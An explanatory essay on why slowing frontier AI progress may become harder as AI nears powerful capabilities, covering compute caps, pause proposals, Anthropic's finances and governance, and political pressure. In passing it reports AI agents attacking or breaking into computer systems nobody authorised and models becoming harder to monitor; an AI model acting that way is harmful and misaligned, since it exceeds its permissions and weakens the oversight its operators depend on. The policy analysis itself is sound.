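# Why slowing AI progress may become harder as AI nears powerful capabilities

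## What does it mean to slow AI, and why might it be harder later?

Slowing AI means deliberately reducing the rate at which the most capable AI systems improve. Those systems and the companies that build them make up the *frontier*. Many people who think somebody should slow the frontier at some point expect the extra time to do the most good shortly before the arrival of *powerful AI*, meaning AI that can do most expert intellectual work, or that can cause or prevent a global catastrophe. The *late period*, which some authors call crunch time, is when existing models come close to that point. A slowdown may also be hardest to achieve then, because companies may have far more money at stake and closer rivals, and governments may see the technology as something to compete for, though more people may be frightened enough to act.

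### What a slowdown can act on

Frontier AI progress has four main inputs: computing power, methods, data and researchers. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic steps on specialised chips, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Better methods and data yield a more capable model from the same number of steps. Researchers find the methods and choose the data, and their experiments also use computing power. Lately AI has become an input too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This loop is usually called *recursive self-improvement*.

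Chips are the easiest of these inputs to count, so the most detailed proposals start with them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict, since by the paper's figures DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two near-frontier models of 2025, took roughly four and five times that much compute to train. Checking compliance is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips. The treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth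 about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

A cap on computing power would not stop progress entirely, because methods and data keep improving. A model trained at 10²⁴ FLOP some years from now will be more capable than one trained at that scale today, potentially much more. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose banning research that leads towards superintelligence, and checking compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This would surely be harder for inspectors than counting chips. A forum post, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, proposes a hard cap on all the computing power used for research and development, to address dangers that could arrive suddenly, and a progressive tax below the cap, to address harms that grow more smoothly with capability. It also proposes a limit on single training runs to guard against evasion.

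There are also less formal ways to slow AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) lists funders ending their funding, researchers agreeing not to do certain work, and companies publishing less of what would help their competitors. She also counts moving effort from dangerous research to safer research as slowing dangerous AI, even if the field as a whole does just as much research.

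### Slowdown, pause and pacing

A *slowdown* is any deliberate reduction in how fast frontier capabilities grow. A *pause* is a slowdown in which one specified activity, such as training a new model, stops temporarily. *Pacing* means keeping capability growth slow enough for safety work to keep up, without a general halt.

Public debate has blurred these terms. "Nobody has given a substantive explanation of what 'slowdown' means," says Ed Zitron, who heads the firm EZ Primary Research, in MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like*. His complaint is fair about the slogan, but less so about the written proposals. Amodei, for example, defines pacing as companies taking adequate time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, with confirmation from outside evaluators. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei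 (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Yet his own company put off pre-training its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. These positions are consistent because the company paused only one stage of work on one model, while the rest of the field continued.

The proposals also differ in length. Anthropic has an experimental 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable ones. The nonprofit AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and Scher and colleagues contemplate a halt that could last decades. A contributor to the forum debate *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* rejects steady slow growth, arguing that if the most complex systems in existence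 are always more complex than any that people understand, slowing down leaves that gap in place. The contributor instead proposes that progress go in steps, with a halt after each until scientists broadly agree that they understand the strongest models.

How long a slowdown can last depends partly on who joins it. A developer or country can slow alone until it loses its *lead*, the number of months it is ahead of its nearest rival. Scher and colleagues guess that a pause by the United States alone might give it around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Slowing together removes that limit, but reaching an agreement and checking compliance is difficult. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks this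 could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

### Why late time may be worth more

In *Slowing AI: Foundations* (2023), AI strategy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued that time is more valuable near the end, and considered whether slowing AI would be more or less achievable then. He called this period "crunch time" and admitted the term was vague, but he meant a time when powerful models exist, the strategic situation is clearer and there are opportunities to act.

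Part of the argument is that safety researchers need sufficiently capable models to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He likens aligning them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He regards current models as rich evidence of what goes wrong, and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. Amodei has an interest in judging that a 2023 pause made little sense, since his company kept building models that year and every year since, but his point about what researchers can now observe holds without that judgment.

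Threats also become more specific. A MyJoyOnline reporter recalls that at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, many people took the gravest scenarios for science fiction. By September 2026, Amodei could cite a real case in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Engineers can design a safeguard against a failure they have seen, and officials can write a rule about it.

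Capable models can also write code, run experiments and test other models, so a month of safety research in the late period may get more done than a month did in 2023. Stein-Perlman adds that a developer with more time near the end can accept more of the extra expense and delay needed to make a particular model safe, which he and others call the alignment tax.

Even with these benefits, late time is not straightforwardly better. Models that speed up safety research speed up capability research too. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its models had become increasingly difficult to monitor as they grew more capable, so later models may be more informative to study but harder to observe. Stein-Perlman himself called the size of the benefits uncertain. He also noted that the world would probably be stranger and changing faster by then, which is in tension with his hope for clarity.

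### The case against slowing at all

Some people think nobody should ever slow AI, and their most common reason is rivalry. President Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Grace, who collects such objections in order to dispute many of them, gives a subtler version of the argument, that appeals for caution will mostly reach careful companies in careful countries and leave the outcome to reckless ones. TechRadar's *The big AI 'slowdown' battle explained* reports that Chinese authorities have described the American appeals as fearmongering and a Cold War move to keep the United States ahead. It also reports the suspicion that talk of doom is a marketing stunt.

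Other objections to slowing AI would apply even if there were no rivals. One is that delay postpones medical advances, so people will die who might have lived. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes this argument with formal models that weigh the interests of people who already exist. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Grace's collection also includes the claims that slowing is futile because the same disaster would follow a few years later, that fast progress is smoother and therefore safer, that advanced AI would lower other risks to human survival, and that regulators understand too little to regulate AI well.

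The worry about reckless rivals applies to slowing alone and is much weaker if everyone slows together. For many of its parameter settings, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* favours fast progress followed by a brief pause at the very end, though it warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Against the charge of futility, Grace replies that societies often hold back valuable technologies. She notes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. This is good evidence that a technology's economic value does not guarantee its development, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because a country that went without a strep vaccine did not give its rivals a military advantage. The argument from lost medical benefits holds up best, since it applies to any delay, however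 well coordinated. Its weight depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the delay would lower that likelihood.

### What would make a late slowdown harder or easier

Stein-Perlman's word for how likely an effort to slow AI is to succeed is *tractability*. He names five things that would lower it in the late period:

- Incentives to make progress seem greater.
- AI has more *commercial momentum*, the push to continue that comes from revenue, investment, contracts and customers already in place.
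- People outside the AI safety community, who may have other priorities, have more influence over the technology.
- *Multipolarity* is perhaps greater, which means that more developers are near the frontier and the leads between them are small.
- Some necessary actions perhaps need *serial time*: each step must wait for the one before, and extra people or money cannot shorten the sequence.

He identifies one factor opposing these, *risk awareness*, meaning how much the people who can affect AI development believe it could cause grave harm.

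He hedges each claim, saying that slowing will be harder "insofar as" the first three conditions hold and easier "insofar as" awareness helps, and putting a "maybe" in front of both multipolarity and serial time. His list has five items on one side and one on the other, but he doesn't weight them or say which side wins, so it identifies factors to examine without settling whether slowing will get harder overall. He wrote it in the spring of 2023, before most of the momentum he had in mind had built up. By his estimate, the computing power for a large language model's final training run then cost around $40 million, a small sum for technology companies worth about $1 trillion.

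The list has at least one gap. Scher and colleagues warn that the tools for enforcing a slowdown may become less effective over time. The longer the world waits for an agreement, the more likely it is that chips will spread widely, bottlenecks in the chip supply chain will ease, and rapid feedback loops in AI research will begin. Leaders who become willing to slow AI only later could have fewer ways to check on one another.

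A slowdown happens when enough of the actors who control the frontier are willing and able to slow down, and these factors can be compared by how they affect that condition. An actor is willing if it would accept the losses it expects from slowing in exchange for more time. Being able to slow requires legal power, technical tools and enough time to use them. The number of actors needed depends on how many others could advance the frontier without them.

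| Factor in the late period | Likely direction | Part of the test it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger incentives | Harder | Cost: a delay forfeits more |
| Commercial momentum | Harder | Cost, and ability where contracts or investors bind a company |
| Influence of outside actors | Harder if they want speed | Willingness, and the number who must agree |
| Multipolarity | Harder | Number needed, and the cost of slowing alone |
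| Steps that need serial time | Harder | Ability |
| Decay of enforcement tools | Harder | Ability |
| Risk awareness | Easier | Willingness |

People may be willing to slow AI but unable to do it. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* points out that the leading companies could, in theory, slow their own models at any time. But 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

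A company that slows alone loses ground to every rival that does not, whereas a company that slows along with its rivals mostly loses time, so each company's willingness to slow depends on how many others do. Stein-Perlman compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. A developer might refuse to slow alone and still prefer everyone slowing to no one slowing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) disputes whether states share this reluctance, arguing from game theory that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

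Stein-Perlman suggests picturing what slowing AI would cost a company as the area between two curves of its profits over time, one if AI proceeds at its default speed and one if it slows. Somebody has to make that loss acceptable to the company. He mostly declined to endorse this picture because he feared it would narrow people's thinking, and it leaves out fear, law and conscience. It still shows why timing matters, since the curves are close together when AI earns little and move apart as default profits rise.

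## How do revenue and investment raise the cost of slowing?

As the rewards for AI progress grow, companies become less willing to slow down. They also sign contracts, borrow and build data centres in the expectation that progress will continue, and they still have to pay if it doesn't. These commitments can leave a company unable to afford to slow down even if it wants to.

Anthropic is a useful company to examine because its chief executive has called for slower progress and because, in October 2026, it published detailed accounts in an S-1, the document American companies file before they sell shares to the public.

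### Newer models earn more

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. If revenue kept growing at that quarterly rate for a year, it would multiply by about 4.6.

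Some of this growth clearly comes from new models. According to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic lists the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 among the reasons its quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132%. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue. That figure probably overstates how much the company depends on new releases. Customers tend to switch to the newest model once it is out, and many would presumably have kept paying for the old one if no new one had come out.

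However, a model that nobody improves loses value because prices fall quickly. According to data from the research firm Morningstar cited by Yeni Şafak, the price of processing text with AI fell 97% between the end of 2024 and the autumn of 2026. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. A company that stops improving its models while others continue has to sell an ageing product while prices fall. If every company slowed together, prices would probably fall more slowly too, so a company faces this loss mainly if it slows while others don't.

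Companies also consider revenue they have not yet earned. In its filing, Anthropic cites an estimate that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031 and calls it probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). A company selling shares has reason to favour a high estimate, but a decision to slow depends on how large the decision-makers believe the potential gains are, and they seem to believe they are enormous. Amodei has called this "the trap". Quartz summarises his argument as saying that so much money is at stake that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow down, and points out that he is in the trap himself, collecting revenue.

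### What a six-week delay could cost

A delay can cost a company more as the company grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's revenue grows fivefold a year, and that a six-week delay in developing new models moves its whole revenue curve six weeks later. On any later date, the company earns what it would have earned six weeks earlier without the delay. Six weeks is 6/52 of a year, so its revenue is 5^(−6/52), or about 83%, of what it would have been. Revenue stays about 17% lower for as long as the growth continues, so the amount lost grows in proportion to revenue.

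At the start of 2025, Anthropic had a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). A 17% loss would then have been $170 million a year. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, gives a run rate of about $68 billion, and at that size the same six weeks would cost about $12 billion a year.

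The percentage depends on how fast revenue is growing:

| Growth per year | Revenue lost after a six-week delay | At a $1 billion run rate | At a $68 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8% | $0.08 billion a year | $5 billion a year |
| Fivefold | 17% | $0.17 billion a year | $12 billion a year |
| Fourteenfold | 26% | $0.26 billion a year | $18 billion a year |

Anthropic's revenue grew roughly fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, going by Digiday's figures. If growth slows as companies get bigger, a delay costs them a smaller share of revenue. But a company whose $68 billion revenue doubles each year would still lose far more dollars from the same delay than one whose $1 billion revenue grows fourteenfold.

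The total revenue lost is less than these yearly rates might suggest. At any moment, a company six weeks behind has missed the most recent six weeks of the revenue it would have had. With fivefold growth, that comes to about $7 billion by the time the company would have reached a $68 billion run rate.

If a small company and a large one are growing at the same rate, a delay of a given length reduces their revenue by the same percentage. An investor who owns 1% of either company loses the same fraction of the revenue behind that stake. The large company loses more dollars, which matters when the loss is compared with a sum that does not grow with the company, such as a fine or the compensation a government could afford to offer.

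These figures are an upper bound on the cost of the delay itself, because they assume that revenue stops growing for six weeks. In practice, existing models keep bringing in money, and customers keep finding uses for them. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that customers who spent $100 with Anthropic a year earlier were spending around $900 by September 2026. Better models explain part of that increase, but some of it surely came from customers doing more with the models they already had.

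A company that pauses one training run can also make up some of the lost time. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research while it delayed its next model, and that Amodei expected this to offset some of the delay but by no means all of it. The lost profit is also smaller than the lost revenue, since serving customers costs money. If the market eventually stops growing, the delayed company reaches the same revenue six weeks late, and the yearly loss disappears.

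Two considerations raise the estimate again. The example leaves out customers who move to rivals during a pause. Recursive self-improvement may also make it realistic to treat a pause as shifting the whole curve. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing describes such a process, in which the computing power the company devotes to its own use of Claude compounds its gains. If that description is accurate, a delay to one model delays all its successors, and the true cost is closer to the upper bound.

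### Bills that arrive whether or not a company slows

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion in computing commitments it could not cancel, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). By 30 September 2026, it had commitments of $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Mint reports $900.9 billion in November, plus $150 billion to $175 billion in agreements without fixed amounts. These later totals include contracts Anthropic can cancel. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion regardless of business conditions, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025.

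Companies commit so far ahead because computing capacity takes years to build. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a company can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. A $3 billion investment requires a new data centre, which takes one or two years, and a $300 billion investment requires new chip factories, which take four or five. Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year. A company close to powerful AI will therefore be receiving, and paying for, capacity it ordered years earlier based on its forecasts.

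Epoch AI itself expected investors to expand in steps, checking the results of each before paying for the next, because returns are uncertain and slow to arrive. This is more hopeful for anyone who wants a slowdown, since each step would be an opportunity to stop. Anthropic's commitments grew much faster in 2026 than this suggests, but they retain some of the same flexibility. The company agreed to pay SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). From early 2027, though, either side can leave with 90 days' notice, which reduces the binding part of the deal to about $9 billion.

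Other contracts allow no such exit. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic has no comparable guarantee of income, because around 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use, and many of them could cut their spending at any time.

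A sunk cost is one that can no longer be avoided, and a rational decision-maker ignores it. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft are largely sunk, since it owes the same amount whether or not it trains a new model next month. The size of the bill is therefore not in itself a reason to keep training, though managers may mistakenly feel that they have to justify what they have spent.

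Commitments can affect even a perfectly rational company in two other ways. Once it has to pay for the chips anyway, one more training run costs little extra. It also needs enough income to meet later payments, so a long slowdown could bankrupt a company that would easily survive a short one.

Anthropic could easily survive a short slowdown. About $69.8 billion of its computing commitments fall due in the twelve months from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That would cover its computing bills for more than a year even if it earned nothing.

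Commitments after the first year will be harder to meet. The Standard reports that Anthropic expects about $447.5 billion of its commitments to come due before the end of 2030. After the first year, that leaves an average of roughly $116 billion a year, about 70% more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Revenue would grow that much in about four months at its third-quarter pace, and Anthropic has at least a year, so it can grow much more slowly than it has been. These calculations leave out salaries, sales costs and any further contracts. They still suggest that Anthropic could meet its commitments even if its models improved considerably more slowly, as long as the number of people paying to use its existing models kept growing.

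Debt puts more pressure on a company, because lenders expect payment on fixed dates and do not share the losses if growth disappoints. Anthropic raised billions of dollars from backers such as Amazon and Google by selling convertible notes, a kind of debt that later turns into shares (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). These notes put little pressure on the company, since the holders become owners. Anthropic may take on more demanding debt later. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi. Amodei has said that he hopes to reach investment grade and to borrow at some point. A company seeking a better credit rating has a reason to avoid interruptions to its revenue.

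Anthropic's suppliers are borrowing too. In its November filing, Anthropic warned that partners might fail to raise the money to buy the chips they had promised it. A slowdown would hurt some of those partners in several ways. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic, sell its models to their own customers, and each own more than $100 billion of its shares at the listing price. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI disappoints, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and promised revenue never arrives. Even a slowdown that left Anthropic solvent could therefore do serious damage elsewhere.

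### What public shareholders change

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest listing on record. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), it raised another $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make chips or sell computing power. The shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at about $2 trillion, then slipped to around $99.

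At the $83 offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, including shares it may still have to issue, or about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors would be unlikely to pay that much for a company they expected to stay the same size, so the share price depends on growth far more than the computing contracts do.

Investors' reaction to the third quarter gives some idea of how much slower growth can reduce a company's valuation. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 145% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third, and its valuation before the listing dropped from $2 trillion in August to about $1.5 trillion. That loss of $500 billion is more than forty times the $12 billion in the example above. Slower growth cannot explain all of it, because investors were also worried about rising interest rates and the cost of data centres. Going by prediction markets, thezvi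 puts the effect of the third-quarter revenue figure at only about 4%, because people already knew that the company had been through a difficult period, but 4% of $1.5 trillion is still $60 billion.

Public shareholders cannot use their votes to make Anthropic go faster. Its seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security, whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in it. But by thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

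Shareholders have influence through the share price, which affects how cheaply Anthropic can raise more money and how much its employees' shares are worth. Most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days before selling, but employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares from the first day. If the board announces a long pause, employees' savings can now shrink within hours.

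A board's formal control has failed under this kind of pressure before. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders under the company's unusual structure, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that he returned five days later, after Microsoft, other investors and employees with valuable shares campaigned for him. The episode shows that a board needs its staff and funders to stay, whatever powers the company's charter gives it. The comparison with Anthropic is limited, because OpenAI's board was removing a popular leader, whereas Anthropic's leaders would themselves be asking for the slowdown.

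Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board may delay a model or turn down profitable work for the public's benefit. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of the people the company affects and with its stated purpose, which is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...", according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic told investors that the law protects directors who make informed, disinterested decisions after considering all these interests, CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) reports. The company also warned that its structure could lead to decisions that lower the value of the shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

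Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have considered more than the price. A Delaware judge confirmed in 2026 that such a company does not have to take the highest reasonable offer when it sells itself.

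The law permits caution but does little to require it. It doesn't require an independent audit of whether the company serves its purpose, and only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth, can sue if the company fails to do so. OpenAI's charter is stricter because it requires the board to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, in matters of safety and security. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

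Anthropic has faced a mild version of that test. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary on safety and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Eleven days later he announced that Anthropic's next model would be delayed by at least six weeks. Public ownership evidently did not prevent a short delay. It is much less clear that Anthropic would accept a long one if its rivals did not slow down too, and thezvi concludes from the filing that it would not.

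Shareholders may not always want speed, either. Before the listing, investors had begun to doubt that the returns would justify the spending. Gavin Ezekowitz, an investment manager quoted by Moran, thinks the market may be moving on from "investment in compute at any cost". If investors refuse to fund the next round of data centres, they will slow AI whether or not they care about safety.

### Systems that people already use

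Slowing the development of new models doesn't require anyone to give up an existing one, but a company may discover that a model is dangerous after releasing it, when many people may already depend on it. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, up from about 1,500 at the end of 2025. Some of them build Claude into their own apps. Alba and colleagues report that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

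If Anthropic suddenly withdrew a model, the businesses that had built products on it would have to find a replacement, adapt their software and test it again. The disruption would immediately harm people who had done nothing wrong, including some of those businesses' customers, who might not even know they had been using Claude. A company that holds back a new model only denies its customers an improvement they do not yet have, and complaints from investors are easier to withstand than complaints from a hospital or bank whose software has stopped working.

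The difficulty is more commercial and political than technical. Anthropic or its cloud partners run the model on computers they control, so they can switch it off, disable a dangerous function or move customers to an older version. But even partial withdrawal costs money. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is around $2 billion. The Indian Express reports that the company keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them. Stricter enforcement would therefore reduce its revenue, though this doesn't prove that the money slows its enforcement.

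A company that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the model. The weights are the numbers a model acquires during training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. People who download the weights can copy and alter them on machines the developer has no access to, so the copies still work if the developer deletes the original. A government could reduce the model's use by forbidding companies to offer it as a service, but it would struggle to find the copies on private computers.

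Such models have quickly become popular. Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported that open models processed more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of what customers spent there, so people seem to be using open models for large amounts of cheap work. Vercel is only one platform, but if others follow the same path, a late slowdown could still stop the next release, while nobody could withdraw the open models behind a growing share of everyday AI use.

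### Chips can serve customers instead

A company that pauses training can use the idle chips for other work. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) expects that the computers used to train powerful AI could later run millions of copies of it. A pause could therefore let a company serve more customers, at least if it had more demand than it could meet.

In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Anton Leicht argues more broadly that fast AI progress would slow itself down, even if no one decided to slow it. Companies determine the supply of chips years in advance, so they have a limited stock to divide between developing new models and running existing ones. As models become more useful, customers want to run them more. If an AI agent can work on a task for twice as long and people use it twice as often, it needs four times as much computing power. Leicht expects companies to respond by moving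 chips from development to customers, while the price of renting chips rises for everyone.

If he is right, part of the cost of a pause should fall as AI becomes more valuable, because chips taken out of training can be put to more profitable use elsewhere. Anthropic's third quarter supports this. The company was so short of computing capacity that it secured $5 billion worth at short notice, at a much higher price than under its long-term contracts. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) names this as a primary reason for the quarter's operating loss. If Anthropic had paused a large training run that summer, it might have needed less of this extra capacity.

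Other figures from the same company suggest that some chips go to its own work rather than to customers. Rai reports that the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, overtook its monthly staff costs in April 2026 and grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Its quarterly revenue grew only about 3.6-fold between the first quarter and the third. Some of this internal use was for sales and operations, but much of it was for writing code and running experiments. Anthropic chose to expand its internal use even while it was paying extra for capacity.

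Leicht anticipated this objection but doubted that AI researchers would break the pattern, because he did not think a shortage of skilled engineers was holding companies back. Anthropic evidently thinks more of this labour is worth paying for. Leicht also says that companies need successful products to persuade investors to fund further progress. If so, the revenue from serving more customers during a pause could help pay for a larger training run afterwards, making a lasting slowdown harder to achieve.

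### Accidents cost money too

A company that moves too fast can also lose money. After its models broke into outside computer systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training. In October, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information about the safety of Anthropic's products, which could lead to further costs or delays. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that investors' immediate question about "model misbehavior" is whether AI companies can keep growing.

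Settlements can be large enough to compare with the cost of a delay. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety on its platforms, according to The Straits Times. Suppose that a six-week delay would forgo $7 billion of revenue, as in the example above, and that its only benefit was to make an $18 billion settlement less likely. The delay would have to cut the chance of that settlement by nearly 40 percentage points to make up for the lost revenue. But revenue overstates the cost. At the adjusted operating margin of about 15% that Anthropic reported for the third quarter, the lost profit would be around $1 billion, and a cut of 6 percentage points would be enough. The true figure probably lies in between, because the company would still have to pay its fixed computing bills during the delay.

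This gives companies a good financial reason to slow down when they expect expensive but survivable accidents, but less reason to guard against the worst ones. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so other people bear any damage beyond what the company can pay. The financial incentive disappears altogether for an accident that would kill everyone. In that case, as thezvi observes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically.

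## Who gains influence over AI as it becomes powerful, and do they want it slowed?

While AI was a minor industry, a small group of researchers, company founders and safety specialists had unusual influence over how developers treated its risks. As the technology becomes valuable, presidents, generals, investors and political donors take an interest in it, and most of them care more about other things than about losing control of AI. If these newcomers want AI to advance quickly, slowing it gets harder as the original group loses influence to them.

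Safety specialists never had much power to compel anyone, though. Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 most policymakers saw AI as the latest consumer app, and it was hard to persuade them to do anything about it. Anthropic settled for supporting transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and helped pass them in California, New York and Illinois. Stronger rules need people with more power than safety specialists have, so the newcomers gaining influence over AI could also make a slowdown possible.

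### The White House

The president has more power over the pace of American AI than anyone else outside the companies. He can veto laws, and his officials decide which chips American companies may export. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Donald Trump sees AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation so that the United States stays dominant. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower progress in September 2026, he and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving. He called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026) and said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated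 Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

That same day, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. It is a one-page agreement, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company commits to four layers of control:

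- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that it does not hack into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own check of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

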